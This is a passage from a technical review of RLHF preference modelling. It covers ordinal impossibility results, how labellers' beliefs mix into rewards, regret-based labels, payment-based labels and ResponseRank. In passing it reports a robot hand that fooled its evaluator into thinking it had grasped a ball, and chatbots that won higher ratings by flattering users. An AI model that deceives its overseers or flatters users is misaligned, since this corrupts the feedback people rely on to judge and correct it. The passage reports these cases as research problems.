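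They compare this to an election in which the queries are voters and the strategies are candidates. Each query votes for the strategies that answer it best, and all the queries with the same representation form a district that has to share a winner. Most work on voting and RLHF, including the work Halpern and colleagues survey, treats the labellers as voters, so the difficulties come from people disagreeing. Here the difficulties arise even if all labellers agree, because different queries are best answered by different strategies and the model can't tell all the queries apart.

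The construction behind the proof is easiest to follow with 100 strategies and the queries divided into ten groups, where queries in group 1 rank strategy 1 first, queries in group 2 rank strategy 2 first, and so on. Zhao and colleagues show that if there are many more queries than representations, one can choose the groups so that each representation contains roughly equal numbers of queries from all ten. The model then can't distinguish queries by group.

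For each representation, the trained model has to spread its probability over the strategies, and at least one of the ten favourites gets no more than 10%. Suppose it is strategy 7. Now let the stakes be high only in group 7, where strategy 7 is worth 1 and every other strategy almost nothing. On all other queries, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings. The trained model's average utility is at most about

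0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019.

A model that always used strategy 7 would get 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, nearly six times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of about 51. The rankings would have been the same if the stakes had been high in another group, so the algorithm could not determine which strategy to favour.

The utilities of all the strategies add up to 1 on every query in this example, so the loss doesn't depend on a few queries with enormous utilities. The loss is worse without that restriction. In a second theorem, which drops it, labellers err according to a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which a response's strength is its utility instead of the exponential of its utility. The factor then grows in proportion to the number of strategies, even though the choice frequencies are now available.

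In this version of the model, responses worth 0.9 and 0.3 give a win rate of 75%, and so do responses worth 0.009 and 0.003. Multiplying all the utilities on a prompt by the same number never changes the frequencies, so they contain no information about the prompt's unit. The frequencies do determine the unit under the usual version, which assumes a different form of noise, but we can't tell from the frequencies which version is right.

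### Backtracking and the compromise candidate

Zhao and colleagues use their analogy to explain why RLHF has been less successful at teaching models to reason than at teaching them to follow instructions. Models that reason well often backtrack: they stop, recheck a step and try again. Backtracking makes an answer longer and is usually unnecessary, but it sometimes catches an error. It resembles a compromise candidate, who does fairly well with every voter but is the first choice of few.

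Suppose a direct strategy solves 80% of problems with short answers, while a backtracking strategy solves all of them with longer answers. A short correct answer is worth 1, a long correct answer 0.9 and a wrong answer 0. The backtracking strategy averages 0.9 and the direct strategy 0.8, but the direct strategy wins 80% of the comparisons. If the model can't tell in advance which problems need backtracking, training on wins alone favours the direct strategy.

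To test whether labellers penalise backtracking, Zhao and colleagues took 50 maths and reasoning questions and generated two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the labeller, preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases. The result was similar with detailed and minimal instructions.

The test supports only half of the argument. Both answers in every pair were correct, so the test left out cases where backtracking helps. Whether labels discourage backtracking overall depends on how common those cases are. Choice frequencies might also help, since labellers presumably reject wrong answers more consistently than long-winded ones. Zhao and colleagues, however, doubt that noise is informative here. Where a program can check the answer, developers can avoid the problem by rewarding correctness directly. The argument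 matters more for tasks such as planning a trip or writing a research report, where people have to judge the result.

### When the exchange rate matters less

Both impossibility results describe worst cases. Zhao and colleagues choose the utilities after seeing what the algorithm does, to make its choice look as bad as possible. Real stakes don't depend on what the algorithm does, and a developer often knows that medical questions matter more than jokes and can weight them accordingly. Even a little information about the strength of preferences helps. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss within a constant factor if it can use a few numerical ratings as well as rankings. The number of ratings grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

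Informative noise also changes the worst case. For a single prompt, with labellers as voters who each follow the usual Bradley–Terry model, Halpern and colleagues report a bound on the loss that depends on how sharply labellers distinguish between responses and doesn't keep growing with the number of responses. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which also studies losses across users, calls RLHF "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner" in its subtitle. These results are more encouraging, but they concern disagreement between people, so they don't provide exchange rates between prompts.

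A model that could do its best on each prompt separately wouldn't need exchange rates, because improving its response to one prompt would never worsen its response to another. Zhao and colleagues rule this out by assuming many more queries than representations or strategies. If the model had a separate representation for every query, their general bound would no longer imply any loss. More capable models can presumably tell more prompts apart, which should make some of these trades unnecessary.

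The reward model would have to be just as flexible. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when a reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and is fitted to everyone's comparisons, the fitted reward can rank two responses in the wrong order even if every labeller agrees on which is better. The weights that best fit the other comparisons may get that pair wrong.

Giving the policy more capacity also doesn't remove the KL penalty. In the example of the medical question and the joke, the policy still had to divide a limited amount of change between the two prompts, even though it could set each prompt's probabilities independently.

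## Uncertain facts: when beliefs are mixed into the reward

A labeller can read the prompt, but the value of an answer may also depend on facts she doesn't know. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take a painkiller tonight on top of a prescription medicine. One answer says yes. The other says to wait and ask a pharmacist in the morning. If the two medicines don't interact, "yes" is a little better, because the user gets a night's relief. If they do interact, "yes" is much worse. A labeller who isn't sure has to weigh the two possibilities, and two labellers can do so very differently:

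| | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of no interaction | 90% | 50% |
| Believed chance of an interaction | 10% | 50% |
| Gain from "yes" if there is no interaction | +1 | +1.8 |
| Gain from "yes" if there is an interaction | −5 | −1 |

The expected gain from "yes" is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 for the first labeller and 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.4 for the second. Both prefer "yes", and under the Bradley–Terry model both choose it about 60% of the time, so we can't distinguish them even by collecting repeated labels.

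Suppose the language model knows that the medicines interact. With a penalty weight of 1, training on a reward gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of "yes" by 1.5. According to the first labeller's values, training should divide those odds by 148, and according to the second's, by 2.7.

The labellers' values can even favour different answers under the same beliefs. If the model assigns a 30% chance to an interaction, the expected gain from "yes" is −0.8 on the first labeller's values and +0.96 on the second's. This difference doesn't show in their choices while each labeller acts on her own beliefs, but it matters when a developer wants to combine a labeller's values with the beliefs of a better-informed model.

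### Savage's axioms

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory uses no lotteries with stated odds. It derives both a person's utilities and her probabilities for the states from her choices between acts. Two of its axioms are forms of state independence, the requirement that her tastes be the same in every state:

- If she prefers one outcome to another, she also prefers it given any event she thinks possible.
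- If she would rather bet on one event than on another for some prize, she would make the same choice for any other prize worth winning.

The second axiom makes it possible to infer beliefs from bets. Someone who would rather win $100 if the medicines don't interact than if they do presumably thinks an interaction is the less likely outcome. But this assumes that $100 is worth the same to her either way. A patient might need the money more after a bad reaction, and bet on the interaction for that reason.

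Savage's axioms don't exclude this possibility. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof. Let p(s) be the person's probability for state s, and let q(s) be any other set of probabilities above zero. Then, for every outcome,

p(s) · u(outcome) = q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(outcome).

If we replace p with q and multiply the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s), the expected utility of every act stays the same. Both descriptions therefore fit the same preferences and satisfy the axioms. The axioms require the same order of outcomes in every state, but they allow the utility gaps between outcomes to differ.

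The second labeller's numbers come from the first's in this way, with multipliers of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If those multipliers apply to everything she values, including money, no choice between acts will distinguish her from the first labeller. But if she values money equally in both states, a bet will distinguish them, because the first labeller would much rather bet that there is no interaction, while the second would be happy to take either side.

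In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used currencies to illustrate the problem. Suppose a euro is worth one dollar if some event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. A person doesn't mind whether she wins a dollar if the event happens or a dollar if it doesn't. If we assume that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens, her probability for the event is 1/2. If we instead assume that a euro is worth the same to her either way, the same preferences give a probability of 1/3.

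A developer can reasonably assume that a bad reaction is equally bad whatever its cause. On that assumption, the multipliers of 1.8 and 0.2 are absurd, because they imply that a reaction is nine times as bad when something other than the interaction caused it. But the assumption comes from the developer. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls state-independent utility a convention "not implied by the axioms". *Realism and representations in decision theory* adds that two such descriptions can fit the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

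### Ways to separate belief from value

One response is to give up the separation. Wakker and Zank's *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (1999) shows that without the axiom about bets, utility can vary with the state and the theory doesn't need probabilities for the states. Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* also lets utility depend on events. It accepts that many probabilities fit, but offers economic grounds for selecting one. A developer couldn't use either response to work out how a labeller's choices would change if she had the model's information.

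In 1961 Jacques Drèze proposed another remedy, which works when people can influence which state occurs. Suppose the first labeller's probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) under one act and (0.6, 0.4) under another, because she behaves more carefully in the first case. Dividing by the multipliers 1.8 and 0.2 turns the first pair into (0.5, 0.5), which could also be her beliefs. But it turns the second pair into (0.33, 2), which can't be probabilities, so the alternative description fails. Baccelli proves that this method rules out every alternative if there are as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. The proof assumes that influencing the state is equally burdensome however she does it, and that the multipliers don't change from act to act.

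Baccelli also shows that influence isn't strictly necessary. Some people judge each act by the worst of several probability distributions they consider possible, so the probabilities they use also vary from act to act. But choices alone can't solve the problem for someone who maximises expected utility and can't influence events, just as a labeller can't influence whether two medicines interact.

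A labeller can simply say how likely she thinks an interaction is. Economists who want to infer beliefs only from choices don't allow such reports, but developers have no reason to exclude them. Developers can also state the odds in the question and vary them. If both labellers accept that the chance of an interaction is 20%, "yes" has an expected gain of −0.2 for the first and +1.24 for the second, so they now choose different answers.

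### Judging unfinished behaviour

Much of the research on beliefs in reward learning concerns games and robots, where labellers compare short clips of behaviour. Each clip shows a partial trajectory, a sequence of situations and actions that stops before the task is over, so the labeller has to decide whether to count what she expects to happen next.

The usual model assumes that a person comparing two clips considers only the total reward within each clip, the partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it by the end. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so partial return favours the first.

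They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. In a task without chance events,

regret = V(start) − [reward within the clip + V(end)],

where V is the total reward still obtainable from a given position with perfect decisions. The car heading for the wall has high regret because its position has become much worse.

To compare the models, the researchers taught people a game in which a van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep, then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average logistic loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well, since the choice a person made typically had a probability of about 54% under partial return and 57% under regret.

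Labels based on regret can also contain information about gambles that ordinary labels leave out. Suppose a safe action yields 0 and a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. Someone who compares outcomes ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11, but someone who compares decisions prefers the risky action only if the prize is 11. Knox and colleagues connect this to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, since comparing decisions means comparing lotteries, which can support a cardinal scale.

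However, the labeller has to know the odds. If she wrongly thinks the chance of winning is 60%, she will prefer the risky action even for a prize of 9. The researchers acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise the best decision, which is less realistic when people lack expertise.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) ask what happens if people judge by regret but developers assume partial return. The network then learns each action's advantage instead of its reward. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any other. If the network learns the advantages exactly, maximising them leads to the same best policies as maximising the reward, which may explain why the usual method works despite its unrealistic assumption. Knox and colleagues suggest that reward models for chatbots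 can be understood in the same way. But an advantage includes a judgement about what will follow, so a labeller's mistakes about the world become part of the supposed reward.

### A theorem that separates goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how to keep those mistakes out. They make two assumptions about the labeller:

1. A reward function r represents her preferences between lotteries over complete, endless trajectories.
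2. She has a fixed picture of how events unfold. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she would prefer the first followed by that imagined future to the second followed by it.

The imagined future must also be one in which the starting point makes no difference to long-run averages. The theorem says that she then ranks clips by

reward within the clip + V(end),

where V is now her own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong. It also says that in any pair of functions r and V that fits all her preferences between clips, r represents her goals. Her beliefs affect only V, apart from a constant in the reward. The reason is easiest to see in two clips that end in the same position. V is the same for both, so it cancels, and a choice between them depends only on r.

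In a simulation, two labellers wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that walls stopped the robot, while the other thought it could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so she valued the other corners highly. They often made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and learned faster when both clips ended in the same position.

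The method still works if people judge by partial return, because V can be zero everywhere. If they judge by regret and hold mistaken beliefs, it fails, and so do the methods based on partial return and regret.

Marklund and Van Roy compare their separation of reward from expectations to Savage's separation of utility from probability. Their separation depends on an assumption similar to Savage's, that the same event always has the same reward and that the labeller can see it happen. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight (2025)* discusses a case where an evaluator couldn't see what had happened. A robot hand was only in front of a ball, but the evaluator thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. The paper proposes modelling such beliefs, but acknowledges that nobody can do so precisely.

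The assumption is a serious obstacle for text, because a response about medicines, for example, ends before the user has taken any. Each response also leads to a different end point, so a label on a single pair reveals only the sum of r and V. The labeller's belief that the drugs might interact remains mixed with her view of how bad an interaction would be. To apply the theorem, a developer would have to show labellers what happened afterwards, such as whether the user slept well or went to hospital.

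*SP3O (2026)* takes a position between partial return and regret. It assumes that labellers understand how events unfold under the policy they are watching, but not that they know the best policy.

### Can developers train labellers to fit the model?

Instead of looking for a model that fits labellers, developers could teach labellers to fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three methods in a version of the van game:

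- Displaying each clip's partial return or regret moved people's choices towards the displayed measure. This can't work in practice, because it requires the reward function that the developer is trying to learn.
- Teaching people to calculate one of the measures also worked, with ten people in each group. When they moved to a new game, the training in partial return still had an effect on their choices, but the training in regret didn't. The researchers suspect fatigue, and people without training were already fairly close to regret.
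- Changing the question had a smaller effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices significantly towards partial return. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect in the original game.

Labellers who followed their training more closely didn't always produce better rewards. In the original game, people trained to judge by partial return kept closely to it, but their labels led to a good policy less often than those of untrained people.

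Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between these models largely disappear when a chatbot gives a single response. Their suggestion of collecting both kinds of label could still be useful, because asking about both outcomes and decisions gives more information than asking about either alone. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying a ticket is usually a bad decision. In the medicines example, a developer could ask which answer was better given that the medicines interact, and separately which was better for an adviser who didn't know they did.

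### Beliefs about the model

Labellers also have beliefs about the system they are helping to train. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but if the trained car will sometimes swerve, a labeller who prefers that road is training the car to risk falling off the cliff.

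In one experiment, people watched a video of a simulated car either driving well or crashing, then chose between faster and more cautious driving. Those who had seen the crash preferred caution more often (p = 0.015, with 46 people per group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that had seen no video. Still, changing people's beliefs about the car changed the labels they gave, although nobody had tried to change what they wanted from a car.

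Dandekar and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting with noiseless labels, if a labeller's estimate of an action's long-run value is off by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before, so with γ = 0.9 the loss is at most ten times the error. They recommend telling labellers about a system's known limitations, or showing them its current behaviour, but warn that labellers may need technical expertise to understand the information.

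### Expert labellers

For questions whose answers an expert can check, hiring experts to compare the outputs removes most of the problem of mistaken beliefs. A pharmacist can look up whether the medicines interact, so her label no longer depends on a guess.

It can also remove information about the stakes. Suppose one in ten pairs of medicines interacts, and the reward model can't distinguish those pairs from the safe ones. Pharmacists label "yes" as better than a referral to a pharmacist for the nine safe pairs and worse for the tenth. "Yes" wins 90% of the time, which gives it a reward advantage of 2.2, whether the interaction causes a headache or kills the patient. If the gain from "yes" is +1 for a safe pair and −50 for a dangerous one, the average gain is −4.1, so "yes" is a bad policy for a model that can't identify the dangerous pairs. An uncertain labeller who knew these odds and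 stakes would always have chosen the referral.

If the reward model and the language model can both recognise the dangerous pairs, they can learn a different answer for each case, and this difficulty disappears. But the pharmacist can't look up everything. The prompt may not mention that the user has kidney disease or has been drinking, and a model trained on more of the literature may detect interactions she doesn't know about. A developer could ask her to label the answers once for each possibility, but the labels still wouldn't show how many nights of relief would justify one bad reaction.

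## Measuring strength of preference directly

A developer who wants to know how many nights of relief would justify one bad reaction can ask people. The question compares the sizes of two gaps in preference, and economists have long argued about whether the answers mean anything. Baccelli and Mongin recount that Vilfredo Pareto considered such comparisons in 1909 but thought them too imprecise for science. When Oskar Lange revived them in 1934, R. G. D. Allen objected that no act of choice can express them, so economists would have to rely on introspection or on asking people. The need to ask people is less of an obstacle for developers, who already pay them to answer questions.

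### Axioms for comparing gaps

Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, assume two kinds of judgement: which of two options is better, and which of two gaps between options is larger. Their eleven axioms fall into four groups:

- Order: both the options and the gaps have a complete and transitive ranking.
- Size: the gap from A to B equals the gap from B to A, equally good options are interchangeable, and part of a gap is smaller than the whole.
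- Addition: suppose B lies between A and C, and E lies between D and F. If the gap from A to B is no larger than the gap from D to E, and the gap from B to C is no larger than the gap from E to F, then the gap from A to C is no larger than the gap from D to F.
- Richness: any two options have another exactly halfway between them, a smaller gap always fits inside a larger one, and no gap is infinitely larger than another.

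If the axioms hold, there is a utility function whose differences rank all the gaps correctly, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary. As with Debreu's theorem, a finite set of responses can meet the richness conditions only approximately. Suppes and Winet say that six household appliances are too few and that more items should give a closer approximation.

A labeller can also compare the strength of her preferences across prompts, for example by saying that she prefers one medical answer to another more strongly than she prefers one poem to another. If the options are rich enough, these judgements set a single unit of reward for all prompts but let each prompt have its own zero point, just as preferences between whole models do. However, they justify a reward only if they match the trade-offs she would make between models.

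Suppes and Winet answer Allen's objection with tests that use choices. A housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer may swap the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender, but not both. She should make the swap with the larger gain. Similarly, a labeller could hold a poor poem and a poor medical answer and choose which one to improve. The test fails if the items affect each other's value, as with the jokes about rival political parties. Suppes and Winet compare this problem to a taste for gambling, which distorts tests that use lotteries.

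### Willingness to pay

Another way to compare two improvements is to ask how much someone would pay for each. If they would pay at least as much for the first as for the second, the first gap is at least as large. Suppes and Winet require only that payments rise with the size of the gap, so a $10 improvement need not be five times as large as a $2 one. The relative sizes come from comparing gaps across the rich set of options.

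Whitfill and Slocum use the dollar amounts themselves to measure strength of preference. They assume that utility is linear in money, so one improvement worth $5 equals five improvements worth $1. Under this assumption, a single payment is enough to measure the utility gap between two responses, without any intermediate responses. A developer could test the assumption with three responses to the same prompt by checking whether the payment for moving from the worst to the best equals the sum of the payments for the two smaller steps.

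Five hired labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and a dataset released by Anthropic. For each pair, the labeller picked the better response and entered the most they would happily spend to get it instead of the worse one. Labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than giving an ordinary label. One labeller entered 6.34 for a pair in which the better response explained common data structures and the worse one was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In another pair, both responses explained "nuclear family" accurately but one was more formal and informative, and the improvement was valued at 0.13.

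Training then replaces the logistic loss of Direct Preference Optimization with a squared error. If w is the payment, the loss on one comparison is

(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)) − w)².

This loss is smallest when the reward gap equals w, so even a single label gives a finite gap. Whitfill and Slocum prove that under their assumptions, with payments for every pair, maximising the fitted reward always selects the most preferred feasible model. Their impossibility theorem rules out such a guarantee for ordinal labels.

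On held-out pairs, the gaps learned from payments had a 56% lower squared error than those learned from ordinal labels, so the payments contain learnable information that the ordinal fit missed. But the error is measured against other payments, so the result would look the same if labellers had paid more for longer answers. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley–Terry model because their distribution isn't logistic. That doesn't follow, because the model describes the noise in choices between two given responses and allows any distribution of gaps across pairs.

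A more direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. The algorithm weighted the two models in a mixture, and it succeeded if it gave more weight to the one the labeller preferred, or to either one if the labeller liked them equally.

| Cases | Trained on payments | Trained on ordinal labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 401 | 90.3% | 83.3% |
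| The 48 where the methods disagreed | 91.7% | 33.3% |

The percentages in the second row add up to more than 100, presumably because either choice counted as a success when the labeller was indifferent. If so, 12 of the 48 cases were ties, and the payments led to the preferred model in 32 of the other 36.

The sizes of the gaps changed the choice in 12% of cases, which gives some idea of how often ordinal labels lead to the wrong trade. The advantage may be overstated, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that had looked promising. And if the people choosing between models had also priced the improvements, they may have just added up the prices.

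The evidence from full training runs is weaker. In a simulation where an existing reward model supplied the exact gaps, training on them gave a 50% higher average reward than training on the order alone, but people can't report gaps so precisely. With real payments, the results for a 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Measure | Payments | Ordinal labels |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.6% | 51.1% |
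| The same, weighted by payment | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Pairs differing mainly in substance | 47.2% | 44.8% |
| Pairs differing mainly in style | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 5.9% | 3.8% |

Payments seem to have moved training from style towards substance, as intended. However, both models ranked held-out pairs only slightly better than chance. The results also depend heavily on the penalty weight β, which was 0.1 here. At 0.01, accuracy was 65% with payments and 50% without, and at 0.25 it was 34% for both, which is below chance.

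### Whose money?

The labellers didn't pay anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite a finding from experimental economics that real and hypothetical payments don't differ greatly. But a labeller pricing an answer that gives the correct dose of children's medicine may not have a sick child, and would then have to imagine what the answer is worth to someone who does. The dataset also pools labels in money with labels that value an improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

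People also differ in how much they can spend. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each labeller's payments by the standard deviation of those payments, arguing that the unit of a reward is arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary for one person's reward, but using a different divisor for each labeller changes how much their judgements count relative to each other. Suppose one labeller prices only medical answers and another prices only jokes, and the medical payments vary ten times as much. After the division, both sets vary equally, so the payments no longer show how much a better medical answer is worth relative to a better joke. Assigning prompts to labellers at random would avoid this.

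### Why a five-point rating isn't cardinal

Developers could measure strength of preference without using money by asking people to rate each output. But the numbers on a five-point scale only show the order of the categories, and the step from 1 to 2 may be much larger or smaller than the step from 4 to 5. Which output has the higher average can then depend on the numbers the developer chose for the categories, just as the winner of a series of races can depend on the points given for each finishing place.

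A slider from 0 to 100 has finer steps, but equal steps may still not reflect equal differences in strength of preference. To justify averaging the scores, the developer would need evidence that they do, which the labeller could provide by comparing the differences directly or by answering questions about lotteries. Amounts of money do add up outside the questionnaire, since someone who pays $2 and then $3 has $5 less to spend. But if labellers only state an amount and don't pay it, their answers are closer to ratings than they look.

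In some datasets, labellers mark whether one response is "slightly" or "clearly" better than another, which describes the gap between the responses instead of either response individually. These labels sort gaps into two ordered classes but don't measure their size, and two labellers may label the same gap differently.

### ResponseRank

Kaufmann and colleagues designed their ResponseRank method for signals like these, which may put gaps in the right order without measuring them. It works in three steps:

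1. Group the comparisons so that the signal means roughly the same thing within each group, for example by putting each labeller's comparisons together.
2. Within a group, rank the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, and add an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom.
3. Train the reward model to make these rankings probable. It builds a ranking from the top, and the chance of picking a comparison next is proportional to the exponential of its reward gap.

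Suppose a labeller had a strong preference in one comparison and a weak one in another. If the reward gaps are 2 and 1 respectively, the correct ranking has a probability of 49%. If both gaps are 1.5, the probability is 37%, so training favours a larger gap for the stronger preference. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Kaufmann and colleagues appeal to Suppes and Winet's theorem that the order of gaps can determine a cardinal scale. The theorem requires a rich set of options, however, and with only the four answers about the sky, the order determined little. If the rankings contain no contradictions, the loss also keeps falling as the fitted gaps grow, so their sizes still depend partly on how the developer trains the network.

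They tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset with four labels for each pair of responses, and scored the reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mainly tests whether a reward model prefers the right answers:

| Signal used to rank the comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among labellers | 55.6 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
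| Random order | 47.7 |

Agreement raised the score by 3.0 points. The gain from stated strength was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.41), and response time did no better than a random order.

ResponseRank matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs when it used agreement between labels to measure strength of preference. But it needed four labels per pair instead of one, so it didn't save labels. The agreement score also counts a "slight" preference as half a "clear" one, so it partly reflects stated strength. The extra labels don't explain the whole gain, since training Bradley–Terry with the same scores as its target probabilities improved its result by only 0.5 points, which could be chance.

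Response time may have failed because of how the dataset was built. The recorded times include time spent answering further questions and writing justifications, and they correlated much more strongly with the length of the texts (0.47) than with agreement (−0.08 within each labeller's comparisons). A simpler interface might produce more informative times, as in the experiment with tilted bars, where times contained information about the size of the difference.

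Real datasets don't include true utilities, so Kaufmann and colleagues could check the fitted utility gaps only in simulations. When simulated labellers worked at different speeds, ranking each labeller's response times separately raised the correlation between true and fitted gaps from about 0.5 without response times to between 0.56 and 0.68. Ranking everyone's times together lowered it to between 0.33 and 0.42.

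Agreement and response time, like choice frequencies, can wrongly suggest that an obvious spelling mistake is a larger gap than a dangerous dose.

### Would money, ratings and lotteries agree?

Lottery questions avoid that problem if the labeller knows what is wrong with each response, but her choices then also depend on her attitude to risk. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *'Cardinal Utility' and Risky Choice*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for a utility scale based on lotteries to match one based on preference differences. With enough options, the scales match if the labeller is always indifferent between a response halfway between two others and a coin toss between those two. Someone who dislikes risk would prefer the halfway response.

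If lottery questions and direct comparisons of preference gaps produce different scales, the lottery answers suit a developer who wants the policy a particular user would choose for herself. The direct comparisons may suit a service with many users better, because they leave out each user's dislike of risk.

The best available comparison of ratings and money for text comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots in each of four conversations. One was an ordinary Llama model, one received a description of the user, one was fine-tuned on many people's pooled preferences, and one was also adapted to the individual. People then ranked the four, rated them from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. The payments were again hypothetical. The average gaps between neighbouring chatbots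 were:

| Gap | Rating | Weekly payment | Log odds of being ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| User description to ordinary | 3.6 | $0.22 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary to pooled fine-tuning | 4.3 | $0.33 | 0.47 |
| Pooled to individual fine-tuning | 1.5 | $0.10 | 0.06 |

The gaps are in the same order on all three measures. Their relative sizes are also roughly the same for ratings and payments, with the last gap making up about 15% of the total on both. But the estimates are imprecise, and the first two rating gaps are too close to order with confidence.

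For individuals, the measures agreed less often. Ratings and payments identified the same favourite 72% of the time, where chance would give about 25%. Ratings and rankings matched only 69% of the time, even though people were answering nearly the same question about the same conversations, so much of the disagreement between ratings and payments may be noise. Behaviour was a poorer guide to people's preferences. The chatbot they wrote to first, or wrote the most to, was their stated favourite only 30–39% of the time.

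Measures can also agree because they share a bias. Kirk and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to more sycophantic chatbots even after accounting for length, and payments could easily reward the same flattery. Their results also concern whole conversations, while a reward model has to score single responses.

Neither this study nor the ones by Whitfill and Slocum and by Kaufmann and colleagues included lottery questions, but they would be simple to add. If a labeller would pay $1 for a better poem and $100 for a better medical answer, and both payments and lotteries measure her utility, she should be indifferent between the better poem for certain and a 1% chance of the better medical answer. Asking her a few hundred such questions about pairs she had already priced would show whether the two methods give the same exchange rates.

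## Orders, sets of utilities and priority rankings

Most preference datasets contain no payments or lottery questions, so developers may have to settle for scores that claim less. Each representation in this table drops at least one axiom behind the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale:

| Representation | Axioms it drops | Data it needs | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinal score | Continuity and independence | Ordinary comparisons | Which of several responses is best |
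| A set of utilities | Completeness | Choices between lotteries, with the option of choosing neither | Which policies are better on every utility |
| A priority ranking | Continuity | Choices between lotteries, including tiny risks | Which policy does best on the first priority, then on the next |

### Scores that carry only an order

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses, and they call this goal order consistency. Let r be the true reward and s the learned score. For any two responses a and b, they require

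(s(a) − s(b)) · (r(a) − r(b)) > 0.

The product is positive when both differences have the same sign, so s must rank a and b in the same order as r. If no two responses have equal true rewards, this holds for every pair exactly when s is an increasing transformation of r. Such a score exists whenever preferences are complete and transitive, and it is enough for a developer to pick the best of several samples.

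Nobody can observe r, so Sun and colleagues aim to learn an order that agrees with as many labels as possible. They assume that labellers are more likely to choose the better response when the gap in r is larger, but they don't assume a logistic curve. But their guarantee is weak. If the learned order agrees with 99.75% of labels, and labellers are right at least 97.4% of the time on every pair, the theorem guarantees the correct order for only 75% of pairs. Labellers who disagree as often as InstructGPT's did are also much too noisy to meet the theorem's conditions.

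Suppose labellers choose the better response more than half the time in every pair. With enough labels, the true order is then the one that agrees with the most labels, because reversing any pair would reduce the agreement. In Xing's example, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% and B beats C 88%. The true order (A, B, C) agrees with 69% of the labels, while the order that Bradley–Terry produces (B, A, C) agrees with 63%.

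The classifier that Sun and colleagues propose doesn't maximise agreement in this way. It treats each response separately as a winner or a loser and learns its chance of winning. In Xing's example, B's chance is higher than A's, so the classifier makes the same mistake as Bradley–Terry.

Sun and colleagues also argue for comparing responses across prompts. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how rewards are distributed, responses to different prompts differ more in reward on average than responses to the same prompt, which should make the labels more accurate. But this assumes that labellers are as reliable across prompts as within one, and picking the best response to a single prompt doesn't require cross-prompt comparisons.

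An order over outputs usually doesn't determine which of two policies has the higher average reward, because an increasing transformation of the reward preserves the order but can reverse which average is higher. The exceptions are easiest to describe with a set of utilities.

### Better on every utility

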